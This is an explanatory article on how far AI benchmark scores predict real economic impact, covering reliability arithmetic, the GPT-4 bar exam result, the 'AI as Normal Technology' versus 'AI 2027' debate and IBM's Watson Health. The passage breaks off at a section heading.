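# From AI benchmark scores to real-world impact: the inference and its critics

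## How test scores became evidence about the economy

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Over the past few years, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have gone from poor to near-perfect scores on many benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Many forecasters infer from this progress that systems that pass ever harder tests of skilled work will soon do such work, and that this will transform the economy and society. Critics reply that scores are weak evidence of how well a system will handle messy work, that field studies find smaller or even negative effects, and that organisations adopt technology slowly.

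Inferring economic impact from benchmark scores takes several steps, and people who disagree about the conclusion are often arguing about different steps.

### Building and scoring a benchmark

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and looked at four parts of each: the phenomenon its builders care about, the task that stands in for it, the metric, and the claim they draw from the result. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to give short answers to word problems. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the stored answer, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

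Benchmark builders can pay experts to write questions or borrow them from exams and older benchmarks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, was among the more expensive to build. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research organisation Epoch AI, says in its podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that experts tried each other's questions to check that the chemistry ones really were too hard for physicists. Borrowing questions is cheaper but can make scores misleading. Calculator-free exams use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so, as Bean and colleagues point out, a model's score on such an exam is a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

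A program can check whether answers exactly match the correct ones, a second language model can grade them against a list of criteria, or people can judge them. Of the benchmarks in the review, 81% use exact matching at least in part, and 41% use nothing else. Fewer than 10% set complete real-world tasks. Only 16% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Why forecasters rely on scores

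*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that most benchmarks are public, so outsiders can reproduce a result, and that scores give policymakers a clear signal. Data on usage, spread and economic impact would be closer to what a forecaster wants to know, but they arrive later and are harder to get than scores. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* acknowledges this drawback, though it still recommends using such data.

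Scores are also used to track progress over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one number, which works because scores rise together even across unrelated subjects. Nobody is sure why, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves open whether a point on the index corresponds to anything in the economy, such as revenue. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) thought nobody knew what benchmark performance meant in the real world, so in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* they proposed another measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human expert time, that they predict a system will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* used the trend in time horizons to forecast when superhuman programmers would arrive.

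### Why benchmarks and economic value came apart

In 2016, few researchers thought language models might do paid work. They needed simple, inexpensive tests to tell weak systems apart, and they did not expect progress to make those tests obsolete so soon. Burnham, who wrote a critique of benchmarks around 2019, recalls that people then made hardly any effort to match test questions to the tasks they cared about.

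The other reason is practical, and it still applies now that models are stronger. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares the field to someone searching under a streetlight. Researchers want to run benchmarks automatically, quickly and often, which restricts them to clean tasks with definite answers, so they have mostly tracked what is easy to measure. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the classic recipe as text-only tasks with easily graded answers that human experts could solve in several hours and AI could not. By May 2026, few such tasks remained. Dropping any one of these requirements allows new kinds of benchmark but takes more time and money. Realistic work is expensive to test anyway, and *Self-Building Benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) gives the cost of developing and updating work-based tests as the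 reason for having AI write the exams.

People at Epoch AI disagree about how much this should embarrass forecasters. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer there, says on the podcast that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA-style questions, he would have predicted far bigger economic effects than had appeared when models were getting half of them right. He suspects that something about long, complex work is hard to capture in a test. Burnham thinks people read too much into the scores, and that a high GPQA score has only ever shown that a model can answer self-contained graduate-level science questions.

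SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited programming benchmark, illustrates Burnham's modest reading. According to Epoch AI, it mainly tests whether a model can navigate a Python codebase and fix small, clearly described bugs, and five software projects supply over 80% of the samples. A near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium Python bugs unaided, but most of a software engineer's job would remain untested. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reach a similar conclusion about newer tests modelled on paid work. They expect that as scores rise, models will be useful in practice, mostly as assistants for isolated tasks.

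Burnham also replies that AI has already had a large effect, visible in the investment it attracts and in AI companies' growing revenue. Investment is weak evidence, since investors may be relying on the same benchmark scores. Revenue is better evidence, though a firm can pay for a tool for quite a while before the tool earns back its cost.

### Five links from a score to the economy

In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the path from invention to impact into stages and matches each to a measure: benchmarks for the underlying model, user studies for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the period in which organisations adapt. Adding reliability as a separate stage gives a chain of five links: a score (say, 90% on a test of assessing insurance claims), reliable completion of real tasks, a useful product, adoption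 and reorganisation by firms, and a measurable economic effect.

The score counts as evidence only if the test has sufficient construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A written exam on the rules of the road, for example, measures knowledge of the rules but is a poor measure of driving. The insurance test must require the judgement that assessors use in their work, and its answers must not have appeared in the model's training data.

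A test score is evidence that a model can reliably complete real tasks only if the result has external validity, meaning that it also holds outside the test setting. A model that succeeds on test insurance claims may fail on real ones, which arrive with missing pages, contradictory dates and a customer on the telephone. The model also has to handle real claims correctly nearly every time. The capability-reliability gap is the difference between what a system can do sometimes and what it does nearly every time. Narayanan lists this gap among the reasons why testing a model does not establish that a product is useful.

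To turn an AI model into a useful product, someone must write software that fetches the right file, protects the customer's data and passes doubtful cases to a person. The product must also cost less than the time it saves is worth. Researchers test whether such products help people work by measuring uplift, the change in a person's speed or output that access to AI causes. If a shop assistant answers 20 customer emails an hour alone and 25 with an AI tool that drafts replies, the uplift is 25%.

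Adoption and reorganisation are both part of diffusion, the spread of a technology through people, firms and institutions, including the changes they make to use it. Even with a working chip, contactless payment needed card readers in shops, new cards from the banks and customers who trusted it. The insurer likewise has to rewrite its procedures and settle who is responsible for a wrong decision. Counting users can overstate how far a technology has diffused. Narayanan compares an early figure of 40% of American adults using generative AI with an estimate that its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

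The economic effect then depends on pass-through, the share of a gain on individual tasks that carries over to a firm's finished output, employment or earnings. If assessing an insurance claim takes a fifth of the time between filing and payment, and AI halves the assessment time, the customer's total wait falls by only a tenth. The steps that AI does not speed up are bottlenecks, which limit the overall gain. Bottlenecks also move. Epoch AI's staff, for example, prepare questions for podcast guests in advance. If AI wrote better ones, the scarce skill would become asking good follow-ups during the conversation. A gain changes national statistics such as total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) only if enough firms achieve it.

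### The arithmetic of a ten-step job

If one wrong step spoils a job, even a system that rarely errs will often fail at long jobs, provided its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the chance of success over N steps as (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the error rate per step. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time would therefore complete a ten-step job correctly about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and a hundred-step job 0.6% of the time.

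Checking makes each step much more reliable. One option is to run every step three times and take the majority answer. Another is to check each step and retry once if the check finds an error. If the check catches four errors in five and raises no false alarms, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 98.8% (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95). If it catches every error, the step fails only when both attempts fail, and the rate is 99.75% (1 − 0.05²).

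| At each step | Success per step | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt, no check | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| One retry, check catches 80% of errors | 98.8% | 89% | 30% |
| Majority of three attempts | 99.3% | 93% | 48% |
| One retry, check catches all errors | 99.75% | 98% | 78% |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split a task into tiny steps and, at each one, sampled answers until one had a set number of votes more than any other. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake.

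Voting among repeated attempts depends on errors being random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates transient errors, which a retry can fix, from persistent ones, which come from a systematic blind spot. *LEAD* (2026) found both kinds in two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, OpenAI's o4-mini model had an error rate of at most 8% at any step on stacks of up to 12 discs, and voting worked. In Checkers Jumping, most steps were almost free of error, but at a few hard ones o4-mini and the later GPT-5.2 went wrong more than half the time, and consistently, so extra votes didn't help. Voting can even lower accuracy. If a system is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, a majority vote among three attempts is right only 35% of the time. The hard steps differed from model to model, which gives some reason to let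 one model check another. Office work is harder to check than these puzzles, however, because checking a legal memo may take nearly as long as writing it.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord gave up the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds, for every model in the data. On Hamilton's estimates, the chance of finishing the two-day task would be about 35% for a typical AI agent and 41% for humans with the same one-day success rate. Compared with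 a constant failure rate, a falling one implies more success on long tasks and less on short ones. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty for how long a task a system can handle with 99% reliability.

Partial marks can hide how rarely a system meets every requirement of a task. AA-Briefcase, a 2026 benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, consists of projects that would take an office worker weeks. Claude Fable 5, then the best performer, met a larger share of the marking criteria than any rival but met all of them on just 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Such a gap is possible because a system that meets each of twenty independent criteria 85% of the time will meet all twenty only about 4% of the time.

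### Three objections that need different answers

When a firm buys an AI system with excellent test scores and its accounts look the same a year later, critics often say that the test may have measured the wrong thing, the system may be unreliable, and the firm may not yet have changed how it works. Each explanation concerns a different link between test scores and economic impact, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

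A model could score 100% on a test that measures the wrong thing and still be unable to do the job. The way to find out is to give it the job, as a writer at Epoch AI did in February 2026 with three tasks that its staff had already done: building an interactive web page for an economic model, writing an article about a set of data, and publishing a finished article online. The AI agents of the time completed none of them well enough to use, and the writer's estimated dates for a 50% chance of success ranged from late 2027 to early 2029. Even so, the trend in scores may still be useful. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that models face a "messiness tax" when they move from tests to real work, which perhaps reduces the task length they can manage by a constant fraction. A constant tax would only cause a delay. For example, if it cut manageable task length to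 an eighth, and that length doubled every seven months, real work would trail the benchmark by 21 months. If the tax grew as tasks got longer, the lag would grow too. The essay acknowledges that it is not settled whether the tax is constant or growing.

Critics who call a system unreliable mean that it can do the work but sometimes doesn't. Better models help, as do retries and human checkers, though these add costs. The useful evidence is the failure rate over many attempts at the same realistic task, together with the cost of catching the failures. A single impressive demonstration or embarrassing blunder provides little evidence.

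Slow adoption would be a problem even if the system were perfect. It delays the effects but hardly changes their eventual size, so a critic who relies on it alone has conceded most of the forecaster's case about capability. Forecasters make a similar mistake when they respond to concerns about procurement, liability or retraining by citing a new record score.

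## The bar exam and the argument of "AI as Normal Technology"

American law graduates have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. In March 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* stated that its new language model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated one, scoring 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, a version that many states share. The report put this score at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, at about the 10th. Many lawyers took the result as a sign that AI would soon do much of their work. In April 2025 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used the same result in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* to illustrate how little a test score can reveal about a profession.

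### The percentile and what it leaves out

Half the marks on the bar exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written answers. GPT-4 got about 75% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with a human average of 68% reported in Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. Martínez (2024) confirmed the multiple-choice score in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, running the questions 50 times under varied settings and getting an average of 75.6%.

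The percentile is less reliable. The exam's organisers publish no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. The figure matches a chart for a February sitting in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score lower than first-time candidates. In a July sitting, the same 298 points would be at about the 68th percentile.

Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time candidates. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6 and calculated the spread from New York's pass rate. On that curve, 62% of candidates score below GPT-4, and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. So 69% of candidates pass, and 31% pass but score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore outscores about 45% of those who pass (the paper's abstract gives 48%).

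| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February test-takers | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's lowest ranking was on the written answers, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's work. That ranking is uncertain because the graders had no official marking guide, had no training in bar grading and did not at first grade blind. The multiple-choice result also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare instruction and 79.5% with worked examples, which correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles, respectively, of people who pass. The researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion, according to *Stellar or so-so?*, a 2023 VnExpress news report.

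This correction matters less for forecasting than the headlines might suggest. GPT-4 still scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, and its improvement over GPT-3.5 is large against any comparison group (from the 2nd to the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates). The more serious doubt is whether the exam measures legal competence at all, and even a score at the 99th percentile would not resolve that. As Martínez points out, the exam covers general principles instead of the law of any one state, and practising lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions. People also take the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had been trained on a huge body of text.

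### AI in legal work since 2023

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz have since tested whether AI helps people do realistic legal tasks. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they gave randomly chosen law students access to GPT-4, timed all the students, and graded the results blind. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently, with the weakest students gaining most.

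Daniel Schwarcz and other colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Some students used Vincent AI, a commercial product that looks up legal sources before it answers. Others used o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering, and a third group had no AI. This time both tools clearly improved quality. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, by 38% to 140% according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). Work done with Vincent AI contained made-up facts or citations about as often as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new errors of this kind.

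AI tools have also done well without a lawyer operating them. The Vals Legal AI Report, described in Legaltech Monitor's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), compared four commercial products with a control group of lawyers on seven kinds of task from large American law firms, such as extracting information from documents. The tools matched or beat the lawyers in many cases, and they were much faster.

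These results come from set tasks, and the trials used students, so practising lawyers may gain less. Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, written by one of the second trial's researchers, says that checking and correcting AI-assisted work had often taken longer than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers, and that evidence has only recently begun to suggest otherwise. Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that many firms also hold back because of the risks, and that his own greatest worry is that lawyers who rely on AI will reason less well.

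Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) doubt that legal services will become cheaper just because AI makes lawyers faster. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, they distinguish outputs, such as briefs and contracts, from the outcomes clients pay for, such as a settled dispute. The outcome of a lawsuit depends partly on having better lawyers than the other side. If AI lets both sides file twice as many motions, neither gains an advantage and the client's bill won't necessarily fall.

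The essay's historical example is discovery, the stage at which the parties to a lawsuit exchange documents. Digital search made each document easier to find, but the number of documents grew sharply, and lawyers could wear down an opponent by demanding or handing over too many. Large companies reported that their average litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. The essay concedes that this doesn't prove digitisation caused the rise.

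Two further bottlenecks would remain even if the arms race stopped. The first is regulation. Most states forbid anyone without a licence to apply the law to a person's circumstances, and it is unclear whether an AI tool that does so breaks those rules. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted its volunteers to help people answer debt-collection lawsuits with a tick-box form, and even that led to a court fight with New York State. The second is that judges must read whatever lawyers file. In *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, Chang (2026) also expects AI to increase the amount of legal work, because cheaper services attract more demand. If so, lawyers could become far more productive without their numbers falling.

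### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Both transformed the economy, but this took decades, and people and institutions shaped how it happened. They predict the same for AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" first questions the bar exam's construct validity. The exam rewards recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well, and gives little weight to practical skills that are harder to score. Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem is general. Sorting legal enquiries by area of law is easy to test because each enquiry has a correct answer. Drafting a filing is harder to test because good lawyers can disagree about how to do it, yet automating it would change the profession far more. Forecasts have the same weakness. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine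 intelligence parity" depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends measuring uplift instead, and in 2025 it described uplift as typically modest. The later legal trial fits poorly with that description, since a 38% gain on a task is large. The trial also suggests that better models improved legal work, at least by students, although nobody could have inferred the size of the gain from an exam result.

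"AI as Normal Technology" next discusses the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do and what it does reliably. Where mistakes have serious consequences, developers can't release a system and let it learn from its failures, which is one reason self-driving cars took so long. Tests can also miss how a system will fail. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which indicated sepsis in old records but didn't help predict it in new patients.

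Narayanan returned to the gap in a conference keynote in July 2026, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a firm could give it those and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably on three attempts in ten at any task, which would make it nearly useless for automation. Benchmarks usually report both as 70%. Narayanan's team measured consistency and three other aspects of reliability, namely whether agents can handle small changes in their surroundings, whether they can detect if they have succeeded, and how much damage their failures do. Over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Those figures average over several measures, so an insurer or a law firm can't use them to determine whether its own tasks have crossed the threshold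 for automation.

Even reliable AI would have to pass through four stages, and Narayanan and Kapoor see a separate speed limit at each:

- *Invention* of new methods depends on computing power and on researchers' willingness to leave popular ideas.
- *Product-building* needs knowledge that organisations have never written down, or will not share with an AI company.
- *Early adoption* takes time because people must change their habits and learn which errors to watch for.
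- *Institutional change*, the slowest stage, means new job descriptions, new ways of organising firms and often new laws.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories as its main evidence for the last limit. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one without changing the rest of the building, which saved little. The large gains came some forty years after the first central power station, once firms had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. However, electrification is only one well-studied case, and its delay reflects how expensive factories are to rebuild.

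Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that economic impact would stay gradual even if capabilities rose sharply. People feel the effects of AI when someone deploys it, and a laboratory discovery doesn't shorten the later stages. If a developer released a model tomorrow that drafted flawless legal briefs, someone would still have to connect it to firms' confidential files, lawyers would have to learn what to delegate, and regulators would have to decide whether it was practising law. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect no single moment when a large part of the economy becomes automated, because when a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to work that machines can't yet do.

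OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in the summer of 2025, and some of them warmed to the essay "AI as Normal Technology" as a result. In a September guide in their newsletter of the same name, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned these new supporters that this was the wrong reason to agree. The argument never relied on progress slowing down, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should affect how sympathetic anyone is to it.

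Their evidence on jobs has been less consistent. The 2025 essay lists translators among the few occupations that had seen substantial losses. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan says that translators' employment has stayed more or less stable, although machine translation came close to human quality almost a decade ago. He uses this to argue that demand can grow as a task gets cheaper.

### The case for a fast transformation

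The best-known opposing view comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander and the others who wrote *AI 2027*. They expect AI to take over AI research, improve itself rapidly and then transform the world, probably within a decade. Their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Alexander wrote.

Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs committees, contracts and training sessions before it installs a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT for a second opinion on a treatment plan the same day. Alexander, who practises medicine, reports that he and a growing number of colleagues do this. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which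 the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Scandals don't necessarily put people off either. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and was briefly suspended, but millions of people went on asking it questions afterwards.

Alexander thinks this speed is possible because AI resembles a person. Few people could have installed and used a statistical model of the 2010s, but anyone who has worked with an assistant knows roughly how to use a chatbot, so a lawyer can consult one as she would a paralegal.

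The argument from capability to impact is much stronger for a system that could do everything a remote worker does. Firms hire remote workers without redesigning their buildings. They set up an account, explain the job and answer questions, and the new worker picks up the unwritten rules over some months. An AI system that could do the same would itself overcome many of the barriers Narayanan and Kapoor describe, by learning the tacit knowledge, building its own connections to old software and checking its own work. It would also undermine their point about people moving to new tasks, because it could learn those tasks too, faster and at lower cost. If established firms hesitated to adopt it, competitors could use AI workers from the start.

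The forecast in *AI 2027* could still hold if most firms were slow to adopt AI, though. The scenario depends mainly on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military. The AI companies have skilled users, little regulation and immediate access to their own models. If AI speeds up their research, the next models arrive sooner and speed it up again, however slowly insurers and law firms adopt them. Alexander expects that the resulting systems could help with the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. He concedes that factories and robots present greater barriers.

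Alexander also denies that learning from the world must be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the decades that self-driving cars took reflect how much data those systems needed, and future systems may need less. This shows that slow learning isn't inevitable, but he gives no evidence in the reply for how soon machines will learn faster.

### How quickly people have taken up AI

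Both camps cite a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the source of Narayanan's contrast between the 40% of American adults who used generative AI and the 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours spent using it. The 40% figure dates from August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Generative AI therefore spread faster by head count. But computers were expensive while ChatGPT had a free version, and most people used AI infrequently. Narayanan and Kapoor write that, adjusted for hours of use, AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC.

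According to the survey, this use raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each figure is a quarter of the corresponding share of working hours, which amounts to assuming that people are 25% more productive while they use AI. At that rate, a 10% rise in national labour productivity would require people to use AI in 40% of all working hours.

Other surveys give very different impressions depending on what they count.

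| Group | Measure | Result | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors, about 2024 | Use ChatGPT for clinical decisions | 76% | AI Futures Project |
| American doctors, 2024 | Ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis | 12%, up from 11% in 2023 | AI as Normal Technology |
| Government employees, 2025 | Use AI daily or several times a week | 51% | AI Futures Project |
| ChatGPT users, 2025 | Use a "thinking" model on a given day | Under 1% | AI as Normal Technology |

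The two figures for doctors almost certainly describe different behaviour. The 12% comes from an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI for something, often for chores such as transcribing notes. A headline about "doctors using AI" could refer to either kind of use.

More recent evidence from law shows a similar gap between having AI and relying on it. Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here's What We Learned* (2026) reports a survey of 200 legal professionals in which more than 80% of legal teams had broad access to AI tools, but less than a third were very confident using them for legal work. Factor, the company behind the survey, trains lawyers to use AI, so it has an interest in finding that they need training.

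"AI as Normal Technology" uses the low figure for "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to show that deployment is not the same as diffusion. Hundreds of millions of people had access to a better model and ignored it for almost a year. The same guide reports that use of the thinking models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so the low use had depended on a menu setting. Some other barriers to diffusion will presumably be as easy to remove, but a rule against unlicensed legal advice won't be.

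Alexander objects to counting hours of use. He points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could get a disastrous policy from a chatbot in one sitting. He prefers to look at how much users are willing to pay, which has been growing fast. Hours are still the better guide to national productivity, since workers can save time only on work they use the tool for, but they don't capture influence over a few important decisions well, and that influence matters more in *AI 2027*.

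### Remote workers, electric motors and courts

In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan challenged the idea that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. He said factory owners had hoped for a drop-in replacement when they swapped steam engines for electric power, but the change didn't work until they reorganised everything around electricity. The comparison is a fair warning about today's agents, which need people to specify, check and connect their work. It is less convincing against the hypothetical AI remote worker, which, unlike an electric motor, could ask what to do next or suggest a better layout.

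Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people. All the signatories agree that if such systems arrived and spread within the next decade, AI would not be a normal technology. The *AI 2027* signatories also agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until roughly that point, with industries handing over tasks gradually as they come to trust the results.

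The remaining dispute is whether a company could build such a worker in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it could not, because the worker would have to learn the necessary skills through long experience in real workplaces, at the pace those workplaces allow. *AI 2027* treats today's progress as an early sign that a company could.

Neither definition settles whether an AI that could replace lawyers would also make lawsuits cheaper to win. If a perfect AI lawyer existed and needed no special arrangements, firms could replace their junior staff within a few years, and the effect on employment might be severe. But clients might still pay about as much to win a lawsuit, because their opponents would have the same AI lawyer and judges' time would still be limited. The remote-worker argument is therefore stronger as a forecast about jobs than about output, at least in trades where people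 compete against each other.

On self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important limits lie outside the AI system. A better model can't make a clinical trial finish early, and Narayanan notes that trials for a new treatment often take 10 to 15 years. This argument is persuasive for medicine but weaker for software or office work, where a trial of a new method may take an afternoon, and it doesn't apply to AI research done entirely on computers. For that research, Narayanan argues instead that current AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result, and that much research depends on judgement that no computer can score.

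### What would change each side's mind

New benchmark records would not settle much between the two camps, because both views are compatible with high scores and with failures at everyday tasks. In the joint statement, they all say that by 2027 or 2028 AI may match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. According to Asterisk, none of them would be very surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. The exception among benchmarks is a small set of tests of AI research skills, such as RE-Bench, which the *AI 2027* authors treat as important evidence of how close automated research is.

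Narayanan and Kapoor have named some observations that would count against their argument. In the original essay, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan also said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over, and there is no agreed way to score the test. In the July 2026 keynote, he still held that an agent could have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without supervision.

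At the time of the joint statement, the other camp's median estimates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for their co-author Thomas Larsen. All three estimates were later than they had been when *AI 2027* came out seven months earlier. If AI companies have automated most of their research by the mid-2030s and progress has not sharply accelerated, the central mechanism in this camp's forecast will have failed.

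Automated AI research is also the development that Narayanan and Kapoor say would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. Narayanan points out in the keynote that it could be hard to recognise, because a company might announce a self-improving system when it has only automated the tuning of its models, which is far from replacing the creativity of researchers around the world.

In the summer of 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* described an attempt at a more demanding test. Researchers gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents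 this as evidence that tests with easily checked answers make automated research look closer than it is. Two papers are a small sample, and agents were improving quickly. But the method could produce a result that both sides would have to take seriously, because an agent that regularly answered such questions would be doing work that Narayanan and Kapoor consider out of reach for now.

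## Watson Health: from a quiz show to cancer wards

In January 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two human champions at the American television quiz Jeopardy!. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* (Lohr, 2021) recounts that the next day IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses in health care, finance, law and academia. David Ferrucci, the scientist who led the project, had warned inside IBM that Watson was a machine for a trivia game. IBM still made cancer its showcase. It spent $4 billion on companies that held medical data, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

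### How Watson answered a clue

Jeopardy! contestants hear a clue and race to press a buzzer. They earn money for a right answer and lose the same amount for a wrong one, so good players need to know when to stay silent. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) uses the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" to explain part of how Watson answers questions.

Watson first identified the type of answer the clue called for, in this case a man. It then searched its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and other texts, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. If the right answer was not among them, Watson could not answer correctly. For 15% of clues, the right answer was not in the top 250 candidates. A quick filter cut the list to about 100. Watson then searched for passages that might support each remaining candidate, using the candidate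 together with the words of the clue.

More than 50 small programs then scored the evidence. For the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974", programs that counted matching words rated Ford and Nixon about equally, but one that compared grammatical structure rated Nixon higher, because the answer had to be the person who was pardoned. Other programs checked dates and places. Finally, a statistical model trained on about 25,000 old clues with known answers combined the scores into a confidence, the estimated probability that the answer was right. Watson buzzed only if its confidence exceeded a threshold that depended on the state of the game.

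Good confidence estimates are valuable even for a system that gets most clues wrong. Suppose a system can answer 40 out of 100 clues correctly. If it attempts 50 at random, it will get about 20 right, or 40%. If its confidence estimates perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it can include all 40 right answers in its 50 attempts and score 80%. By 2010, Watson got about 85% right when it attempted the 70% of clues with its highest confidence estimates. Champions usually got 85% to 95% right on the 40% to 50% of clues where they won the buzzer.

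IBM also tested whether this skill carried over to factual questions from a government-run competition for search systems. In 2008 an unmodified Watson got about 35% right. After researchers added components built for that competition and retrained the final scoring on its questions, Watson got more than 60% right. Adapting Watson therefore required new questions with known answers, even though both sets consisted of short factual questions.

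### What cancer treatment lacked

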